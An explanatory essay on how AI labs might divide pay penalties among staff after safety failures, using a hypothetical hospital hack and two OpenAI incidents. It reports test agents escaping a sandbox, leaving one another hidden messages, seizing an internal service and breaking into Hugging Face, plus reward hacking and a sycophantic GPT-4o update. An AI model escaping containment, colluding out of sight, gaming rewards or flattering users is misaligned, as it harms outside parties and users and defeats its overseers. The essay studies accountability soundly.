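# Individual and collective pay penalties when many AI lab staff share responsibility for a safety failure

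## Why is it hard to decide whose pay to cut?

Some companies cut staff pay after a serious failure. They shrink bonuses, cancel awards that are not yet due, or ask for money back. Banks do this under rules that regulators tightened after the 2008 financial crisis. Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), could do the same when a model causes harm that better precautions would have prevented. None appears to have published a scheme for doing so. Most of the evidence on such pay cuts therefore comes from banks, other companies and experiments, and may apply only partly to AI labs.

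In a hypothetical case, a lab releases a coding model in March. Three weeks later, attackers use it to break into a hospital's network by describing the job as a security exercise. Researchers had skipped the test for that kind of request because it would have taken ten days. Engineers had built a filter to block such requests but had switched it on only in the chat product, not in the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. Policy staff had let the model through without the second review that their rules required for any model with new hacking skills. Leadership had approved the launch date before any test results came in.

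Each group does different work between training and release. Researchers train the model, choose which dangerous abilities to test for, and run the tests. Engineers build safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and connect the model to products. Policy staff write the rules on which reviews a release needs and make sure those reviews happen. Leadership sets the schedule and decides whether to launch.

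Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership makes the final decision on them, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group may favour deployment or ask for more testing or stronger protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership briefs the board committee on safety tests of major models, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, so what the committee knows depends partly on what leadership passes on. Under an earlier beta version of the framework, one team wrote the risk reports and collected proposals from others, including Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research, so at least five teams could contribute to a single recommendation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call a release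 the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations the lab ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

At the invented lab, the board asks each group to explain itself. The researchers say a working filter would have stopped the attackers even without the test. The engineers say the test would have exposed the gap in the filter. Policy staff say leadership could have delayed the launch until the second review took place. Leadership says three groups of specialists could have raised an alarm and none did.

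All four statements are true, but none of them clears anybody. Every group here included someone who was pivotal, meaning that a different choice by that person alone would have changed the outcome. If the facts were slightly different, few people would be pivotal. For example, if two engineers had each left a separate hole in the filter, either one wide enough for the attackers, closing one hole would have left the other open. Each engineer could then truthfully say that careful work on his own part would have protected no one. If everybody at the lab were in the same position, the lab would have what *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which no single person is responsible in this counterfactual sense.

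### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute to government decisions in many different ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. A company faces the same problem when many people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

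Missing evidence is only part of the difficulty. In a later restatement, Thompson (2004) held in *The Problem of Many Hands* that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible. If the invented lab had a perfect log of who skipped, misconfigured, waived and approved what, it would know what happened but would still have to decide whose bonus to cut and by how much.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the idea to computing in 1996. She noted that the most visible causes of a mishap often lie somewhere other than the place where people took the decisions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, set out the four levels at which she saw this happening:

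- a company builds software without any one person answering for all the development decisions;
- separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and often add code from outside;
- the finished system depends on other software, which may itself be unreliable;
- hardware contributes too, so that investigators may struggle to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine.

Machine learning spreads the work across more people. Cooper and colleagues describe one group choosing the data and framing the task, another picking the type of model, developers training and comparing many versions, and another group monitoring the model in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow at each later stage. Many systems also contain a ready-made model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical problem that people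 can address.

When work is divided among many people, knowledge of the risks is divided too. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis of the EU's AI Act, describes responsibility, control and knowledge as so fragmented across the chain of firms that build and run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that no participant has a complete view of the risks. The invented lab has the same problem within a single company. Its researchers knew about the missing test and its engineers knew how they had set the filter, but nobody knew both.

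Thompson thought blame could still be assigned. Under his test, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as he or she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People make different excuses under each of these two conditions. The usual excuse about causation is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejected this excuse because if it works for one person, it works for each of the others, and no one is left to blame.

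The excuse of compulsion is harder to dismiss when a company has a launch date. The researcher who skipped a ten-day test may have had only eight days. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches before resigning, wrote in 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, lists safety reviews without a veto and targets that reward releases among the warning signs. Thompson takes this sort of pressure into account but doesn't let it excuse everything. An official who had "no choice" usually had a few bad options, and it is fair to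 judge him against those. The researcher's options probably included telling someone in writing that the test had not happened.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act, or less to blame, because others share the task. Unlike the problem of many hands, it affects how staff behave before the failure. For example, an engineer may leave a filter unchecked because they assume a reviewer will look at it. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect in experiments.

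### What a company can take back

Pay cuts come in several forms, which differ mostly in timing. Suppose an engineer works on a team of ten at the invented lab. At the end of the year, the lab sets aside $10,000, called the bonus pool, to divide among the team as variable pay, the part of pay that it can raise or lower from year to year. Her share is $1,000. The lab gives her $400 at once and defers the other $600, which means that it has awarded the money but will hand it over later. The deferred pay vests, or becomes hers to keep, in installments of $200 at the end of each of the next three years.

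If the lab learns of the failure before it divides the pool, it can shrink the pool by a fifth, to $8,000, and her share drops to $800. She loses $200 that nobody had yet promised her.

Suppose the failure comes to light eighteen months after the award. By then she has $600, made up of the original $400 and one vested slice of $200, and another $400 has yet to vest. Malus means cancelling or reducing pay that a company has awarded but not yet paid out or allowed to vest, so it can cost her at most $400. Clawback means recovering pay that she has already received or that has vested, so it can recover the other $600. She may have spent that money or paid tax on it, so clawback is harder to carry out. After three years the whole award has vested and only clawback is possible. In a lab that pays mostly in equity, these amounts would also change with the value of the shares.

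One frontier lab has had a term that put vested pay at risk, though for a purpose unrelated to safety failures. Departing OpenAI employees had to accept non-disclosure and non-disparagement provisions or risk losing all their vested equity, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions*, from May 2024. Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and was fixing the paperwork.

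### Three answers

The simplest answer is a collective cut, which reduces the variable pay of everyone in a group after a failure, whatever each person did. The invented lab would take a fifth off the bonus of everybody in research, engineering, policy and leadership. It would not have to work out who was pivotal, and anyone who noticed a colleague cutting a corner would have a financial reason to speak up. But the cut would also penalize people who did nothing wrong, so a researcher who protested against skipping the test would lose the same fifth as the colleague who skipped it. Philosophers have long disputed how to hold a group responsible for harm that only a few members caused without treating the rest unjustly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes this problem and also the opposite worry, that some harms are the work of the whole group and refusing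 to blame the group may make them harder to prevent.

An executive duty makes a named senior manager answer for failures in an assigned area unless he or she took reasonable steps to prevent them. It is modelled on the UK's Senior Managers Regime, the part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime that covers named executives of financial firms. A statement of responsibilities records which areas each manager answers for. Reasonable steps are what a person in that manager's position could reasonably be expected to do to stop a breach from occurring or continuing. At the invented lab, the statement might make the head of engineering responsible for launch safeguards. Her pay would then depend on whether she had, for instance, required someone to confirm that the filter covered every route to the model.

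If the rule followed Thompson's reasoning, the executive could not escape a pay cut by saying that she had never heard of the misconfigured filter. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. This reasoning is weakest when the executive lacked control. If her colleagues set the launch date over her objections, she may be held responsible for a risk that she had no power to remove.

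The third answer, an individual penalty, cuts a named person's pay for his or her own part in a failure. It comes closest to the personal responsibility that Thompson defends, and it spares the researcher who protested. It also needs the most investigation, because the lab has to establish what each person did, knew and could have done instead. The lab will be tempted to stop at the person closest to the accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the case of a safety driver in an automated car that struck a bicyclist. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the bicyclist. The paper borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a larger system. In the invented case, the engineer whose name is on the filter settings would be easy to blame in this way.

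Thompson thinks investigators can pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do. He concedes that even then, the damage from an organisational disaster is often more than the individuals involved can together fairly answer for. He proposes giving named people the job of monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its defects, so that if another disaster happens, somebody clearly had that duty. This looks much like an executive duty, except that he wants new posts for it, with enough independence to resist pressure from the rest of the organisation.

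### What the penalty is for

Much of the disagreement over these answers is about what a pay cut should achieve. One aim is deterrence, since staff who expect to lose money for carelessness should take more care. That only works if they can connect the penalty to something they control. Thompson warns that incentives lose their effect when they are attached to actions people could not reasonably believe they were responsible for. Penalties based only on bad results can also encourage the wrong behavior. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and they would have reviewers judge the quality of a decision by what people knew at the time. A lab that docked pay after every incident might discourage staff from reporting incidents without preventing them.

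Fairness depends on what each person did. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual condition that a person must have had some influence on an event before it makes sense to blame her for it. Among people who meet that condition, fairness calls for a heavier penalty on those who knew more or had more freedom to act, but it doesn't determine how much heavier. Thompson notes that one official can be more to blame than another without their degrees of fault translating into proportionate shares of compensation. The invented lab could agree that the engineer was more at fault than the policy reviewer and have no idea whether their penalties should be $400 and $200 or $400 and $50.

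A penalty can also show the hospital, regulators, journalists and the lab's customers that someone answered for the failure. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as an actor's enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The actor may be a corporate officer who has to answer because of their position, even if someone else did the damage. So if the chief executive of the invented lab publicly gave up a bonus, the hospital might be satisfied, but the engineers would have no new reason to check their filters. A private deduction from the engineer's deferred pay would give them a reason to check, but it would not satisfy the hospital.

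Naming nobody also has drawbacks. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately assigned no individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson finds the political calculation understandable but considers the drawbacks serious. One is that an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for people making later decisions.

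## How was responsibility spread in documented AI lab failures?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two of its failures. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged rash decisions, then withdrew it within days. In both cases, OpenAI describes what its staff noticed and what the company decided, but rarely who made the decision.

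### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards the model needs. Staff run these tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model off the internet, and switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. In July 2026, agents got out of the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test tasks. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

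OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in May, inside an internal service meant to supply them with software. The messages built up into a sort of message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whether the team told anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who summarise the UN panel's brief, write that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

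The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. They also saw that the agents were using the service to move through the network, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

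The on-call staff's share of responsibility for the attack is unclear. They knew a good deal and considered stopping the test, but OpenAI writes that they "advised", which leaves open whether the decision was theirs. It doesn't say whom they advised, what instructions they had for a case like this, or whether they had heard about the events of May. If they hadn't, they may have seen a hacking test in which the agents were hacking somewhat more than expected.

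A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and, by the end of 6 July, had closed the weaknesses they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. But responders had identified the board eight days before the investigation began. Either nobody told those leaders about it, or somebody did and they took no notice.

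OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after another internal alert. It then told Hugging Face, blocked the test from running, and made the matter public on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage.

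The restart on 7 July is the decision that most clearly made a difference. The attack grew out of tests that ran after that date, so a longer pause would probably have prevented it, at least while the pause lasted. Whoever approved the restart may therefore have been pivotal, depending on how OpenAI makes such decisions. One person's refusal would have prevented the restart if two people both had to agree, but might have changed nothing if either could approve it alone. OpenAI doesn't say which arrangement it had, or whether anyone formally approved the restart.

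Stopping the test on 27 June might have achieved less, because a later test could have had the same result. The research model had been trained while agents could still use the first message board, and after OpenAI rebuilt the service, its agents found a new way to leave messages. Stopping the test would have helped most if it had led staff to connect the June alert with what the internal team saw in May.

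Other people contributed without facing any such choice. Researchers gave agents some training tasks that the agents could not complete in the intended way. In one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer, and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI says it found this pattern when it reviewed records of the relevant training runs after the incident. If so, the researchers who set the tasks did not know they were encouraging this behaviour, although they may have had reason to check, because OpenAI had long known that models look for unintended ways to earn reward.

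Somebody also chose where to monitor for misbehaviour. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research. The company estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though it was assessing its own tool with hindsight. Even if the estimate is right, the page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. An alert reached staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

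The table below sorts these contributions by kind of work, because OpenAI often does not name the department. "Not stated" means that OpenAI did not answer that question in its account of the incident. A "lapse" here means something that went wrong in a group's area of work, whether or not anyone in the group was at fault.

| Group | Lapse | Information held at the time | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
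| Research | Some training tasks were impossible by the intended route, and cheating sometimes earned a reward | An internal team, department not stated, saw the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI found the pattern of rewarded cheating only afterwards | Not stated |
| Engineering, including security | The test kept running after the alert of 27 June. The repairs of 5 and 6 July did not prevent a new escape | Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. On 5 July they found that the service was under outside control | On-call staff advised on whether to stop the test. Who had the final say is not stated. Responders could take the service offline, and did |
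| Policy or safety | The company had no detailed procedure for escalating this kind of misbehaviour | Not stated for the weeks before the attack | Not stated. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to leadership |
| Leadership | Hacking tests restarted on 7 July before leaders understood the agents' communication | Leaders of incident response knew the service had been taken over, but not about the message board. What top executives knew is not stated | Someone could have delayed the restart. Who is not stated |

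The row for policy or safety has the least information. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee took part in reviewing the repairs and the investigation, but neither appears in its chronology of May, June and early July. They may not have known, or they may have known and the published version doesn't show it. Whether anyone there deserved a penalty would depend heavily on which is true.

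### What the outside reviews looked at

The main outside review tried to understand what the AI agents had done and why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, supplied a third investigator. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

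Sources differ on the period the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research (2026), which published the same review, gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the observations of late May. The longer period includes the on-call staff's advice and the restart, but an investigation of the agents' actions does not necessarily establish which employee approved what.

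The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR did not present its work as a full investigation of causes. METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, interviews with staff, the ability to rerun the models, and access to complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The interviews would probably matter most for questions about pay, because transcripts of the agents' work can show when a message board appeared, but not why an employee thought it was harmless.

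The UN panel adds a broader judgement but little independent evidence about the staff, because its brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's review and wider research. The immediate lesson in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. According to a passage of the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring and response all failed at the same time. In a large company, different people usually look after each of these. All four had to fail for the attack to go as far as it did, so a person in charge of one could point to the failures in the other three.

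How OpenAI classified the problem may also have affected who dealt with it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment: the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. A security team that finds an intruder will naturally remove it and fix the vulnerability. An alignment researcher might have asked why the agents were cooperating at all, and whether the next batch of agents would do the same. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take several specialist teams, including alignment, safety and security.

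Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this emphasis on the models. They argue that investigations focused on model behaviour, instead of management's decisions and the environment the company designed, risk helping the company defend itself. Their argument concerns what investigators should examine and does not establish that any particular manager was at fault. It fits the published record, which covers the agents almost hour by hour in places but the restart in a single sentence.

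More may still come out about the staff's part in the incident. A US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission have opened inquiries, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Some state attorneys general are investigating jointly, and four, including Alabama's, are investigating on their own. Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, according to Axios. Investigators who can demand internal messages could find out who knew about the message board and who agreed to restart the tests.

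### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's earlier failure was less dramatic but reached far more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

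A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its staff often test many small changes to a model separately and then combine them into one update. The April update included changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of past conversations, and newer data, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One change rewarded the model during training for the sort of answers users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

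If that assessment is right, the failure is close to a pure case of the problem of many hands. A researcher who worked on the memory feature could have tested it carefully, found that it helped, and still contributed to the failure. The fault appeared only in the combined model, so finding it was the job of the people who checked that model before launch.

They had four main kinds of evidence, which did not all point the same way:

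- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, where a small share of users tries the new version, people seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause directly.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

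None of the testers explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. That research was not yet part of the checks before launch, and none of those checks measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experienced people's bad feeling about an update was enough reason to hold it back despite its good scores. It launched the update, citing users' positive reactions. In its post-mortem, OpenAI calls this decision "the wrong call".

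OpenAI had reason to give the expert testers' doubts more weight than their number suggested, because they were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on a fixed set of questions or on users' approval. The decision to launch looks more reasonable if one considers only the amount of evidence on each side, since numbers from two kinds of test favoured it and the testers' objection was vague. But the A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault, because it relied on users' approval and people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI also says it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

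Staff corrected the mistake much faster than in the Hugging Face case. They watched early use of the update for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Here too, the table follows the type of work. The expert testers appear under research because OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers.

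| Group | Lapse | Information held at the time | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Several changes that looked good separately caused sycophancy when combined. No test before launch measured it | Staff knew sycophancy was a risk in GPT-4o. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | Testers could voice doubts. OpenAI mentions no power to block the launch |
| Engineering | The A/B test did not have the right measures to detect sycophancy | Users in the trial seemed to like the update | Not stated before launch. Afterwards, staff reversed the update in about a day |
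| Policy or safety | The review process did not treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch | Not stated | Safety evaluations could block a launch, mostly over harm by malicious users |
| Leadership | The update went out despite the testers' doubts. Whether senior leaders took that decision is not stated | Whoever decided had the test results and knew of the testers' doubts | Whoever decided could have withheld the update. Names and rank are not stated |

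OpenAI uses "we" throughout its explanation for the people who trained, tested and launched the model, so readers can't distinguish a tester who raised a doubt from the person who overrode it. Outside commentators have largely had to rely on this post-mortem, which is the company's own account. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Engineers often write such documents without naming individuals, because colleagues describe their mistakes more openly when they don't expect punishment. Leaving out names helps a company learn from a failure, but makes the document a poor basis for deciding whose bonus to reduce.

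### Warnings in one place, decisions in another

OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o does not mention any effect on pay. The action plan in its Hugging Face report covers security, monitoring, model training and incident handling, but not pay. Companies usually keep pay decisions private, so staff may still have lost money. But neither document shows how a lab turns a safety failure into a pay cut.

In both cases, the people who had the first warning were apparently not the people who decided what to do. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, but someone else seems to have decided to restart the tests in July. Expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and somebody else weighed those doubts against the numbers. The early warnings were also weak. No one in May predicted an attack on another company, and no tester is on record as saying that the update would harm vulnerable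 users.

In the GPT-4o case, the testers' doubts reached whoever decided to launch the model, and that person or group went ahead. Anyone reviewing their pay would have to judge whether that was reasonable given the evidence they had. In the Hugging Face case, information about the message board apparently never reached the leaders of incident response in a form they understood. Reviewers would have to find out who should have told them, and whether anyone had given staff a clear way to do so. Penalising the leaders for ignoring a warning would be unfair if they never received it, though they might still be accountable for a company in which such warnings got lost.

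OpenAI does not name the owner of the decision in either account. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before labs act on an important decision, they write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what the challengers said, and who decided. The record would also state whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, with the outcome added later. They want the owner to be an identifiable person, not a committee or a job title. For GPT-4o, much of this information exists at the level of groups. The evidence and the testers' doubts are public, and the rollback showed that the company could undo the launch, so only the identity of the person who decided is missing. For the restart of 7 July, it is also unclear whether anybody objected.

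OpenAI has since promised some of what was lacking. It plans to specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and to clarify who may pause the activity, isolate systems and approve bringing them back. It now expects staff to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule would have made the on-call decision of 27 June easier to judge afterwards by providing a standard to compare it with.

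Even so, a record showing that one manager had approved the July restart would not have been enough to decide whose pay to cut. If she knew about the message board and had not asked what it was for, she would bear a good part of the blame. If nobody had told her, more of it would belong to the people who knew and kept quiet, or to whoever had left them without instructions. The record would also have to include what she knew that morning, and someone would have to write that down before the tests began.

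## Can blame be divided into individual shares?

To find who caused a failure, investigators often start with the but-for test, which counts a person's lapse as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. This is the same as asking whether the person was pivotal. The test works well when every lapse was necessary, as in the hospital break-in at the invented lab, but badly when either of two lapses would have been enough.

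Suppose the facts at the lab had been slightly different. The researchers trained the filter on the wrong examples, so it could not recognise a break-in described as a security exercise. The engineers, as before, left the filter switched off in the interface that the attackers used. Either mistake alone would have let the attackers through. Leadership approved the launch without asking for a review. Policy staff did not enforce the lab's gate, a rule that blocks a release until a second review is complete. A review would have found both faults, so leadership and policy staff could each have prevented the break-in.

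The break-in required lapses by leadership, policy staff, and either engineering or research, and all four groups lapsed. Under the but-for test, leadership and policy staff caused the break-in, but the engineers and researchers did not. The filter would have missed the attack even if the engineers had switched it on, and a better filter from the researchers would still have been switched off. Together, however, the two groups left the lab without a working filter.

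*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) gives a simpler example, in which Mr. B wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, so under the but-for test nobody's vote caused the victory. Lawyers avoid this problem with the NESS test, which counts a lapse as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) compares the NESS test with Halpern's own approach. Under the NESS test, all four groups at the lab caused the break-in, since engineering's mistake was necessary in the set of leadership, policy staff and engineering. But the test only separates causes from non-causes, so a board can't use it alone to decide how much pay to cut.

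### Two ways to count

Chockler and Halpern measure how far each person was from being pivotal. They count the smallest number of other people, k, who would have had to act differently for this person's choice to decide the outcome. The person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

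At the lab, leadership and policy staff were each pivotal as things stood, so for each of them k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. Engineering was not pivotal but would have been if research had done its job, so its k is 1 and its degree is 1/2. Research also gets 1/2, because it would have been pivotal if engineering had switched the filter on.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of how to share the gains or losses of joint action. The calculation starts with a lab where nobody has lapsed and adds the four lapses one at a time. The group whose lapse makes the failure certain takes all the blame for that order. A group's Shapley value is its average blame over every possible order. In symbols, let v(S) be 1 if the lapses of the groups in S are enough to cause the failure, and 0 otherwise. A group's value is the average, over every order, of v(S with the group added) − v(S),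 where S is the set of groups that came before it.

Four groups can line up in 24 orders. Engineering's lapse triggers the failure only if leadership and policy staff have already lapsed and research has not. That happens in two orders: leadership, policy, engineering, research; and policy, leadership, engineering, research. Engineering's value is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and so is research's. In the other 20 orders, a lapse by either leadership or policy staff triggers the failure. The two are interchangeable, so each does so in 10 orders and gets 10/24, or 5/12.

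If the board had cut staff pay by $12 million, leadership would have lost $5 million, policy staff $5 million, and engineering and research $1 million each.

The two methods disagree partly because Chockler and Halpern count only the fewest changes needed to make a group pivotal. Engineering needs one change, so its degree of responsibility is half of leadership's. The Shapley value also depends on how many of the possible orders make engineering pivotal. Few do, because two other groups must already have lapsed and a third must not have, so engineering's share is only a fifth of leadership's.

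The degrees of responsibility also add up to 3, so if the board multiplied each of them by $12 million, it would collect $36 million. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures by AI agents to particular steps, describes the same double-counting in a smaller case. If a failure needs two bad steps, correcting either one prevents it, so each step looks fully responsible and the effects add up to about 2. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Shapley values always add up to the whole because exactly one unit of blame is assigned in each order. The board could divide the degrees of responsibility by 3 and charge $4 million, $4 million, $2 million and $2 million, but nothing in Chockler and Halpern's definition supports doing so. They meant to measure how critical each action was, and they remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

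Both methods have the awkward feature that one group's mistake can reduce another group's blame. If the researchers had trained the filter properly, the failure would have depended equally on the other three groups, and each would have owed $4 million under the Shapley value. The researchers' mistake therefore cuts the engineers' penalty from $4 million to $1 million and their degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, although the engineers did the same thing in both cases. American tort law often does not allow this reduction. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If two people break a $100 bottle and one of them cannot pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

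### Fault needs its own assessment

Neither method measures fault. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold only 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Both methods treat the two people alike, though many would put more blame on the one who dumped 900 pounds. The calculations also leave out what each person knew, how hard it would have been to act differently, and whether they really had the authority to do so.

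Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is a person's average degree of responsibility over all the situations he or she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knew who had it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the researchers at the lab had thought a review had a 90% chance of catching any mistake in the filter, their degree of blame would be at most 1/10. The board could still say they should have known better, and base the calculation on what a careful researcher would have believed.

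*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses a formula from earlier work that reduces blame according to the cost of acting differently. Blame is the amount by which a different action would have reduced the chance of harm, multiplied by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of that action and N sets how much cost should count. If an extra check would have cut the chance of a break-in by 40 percentage points and its cost was a quarter of N, the blame for skipping it would be 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.3. Cost can include time, effort and unpleasant consequences, so a researcher who would have been fired for delaying the launch gets a lower score than one who just wanted to go home. But someone has to choose N, and a board that cares a great deal about launch dates may choose a low one, so that the same cost reduces blame more.

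Authority is easy to misjudge from an organisation chart. A policy reviewer may have the formal power to block a launch even though her manager has told her never to use it. In the calculation, she is as pivotal as a reviewer who is free to use that power.

A person can also break a rule without affecting the outcome. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) describe a collision at a junction. One driver ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other was driving legally but would probably have avoided it by speeding. If blame depends only on outcomes, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this as a limit of their approach and see judgments based on rules and duties as a complement to it.

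The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, combines cause and fault by dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this two-step process. A board could take a cruder approach and keep the full charge for leadership and engineering, halve it for policy staff who had been under pressure, and drop it for researchers who could not have spotted their mistake. Leadership would lose $5 million, policy staff $2.5 million and engineering $1 million, for a total of $8.5 million. To collect the full $12 million, the board would have to charge the engineers more because the researchers had a good excuse.

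### Which rule is best?

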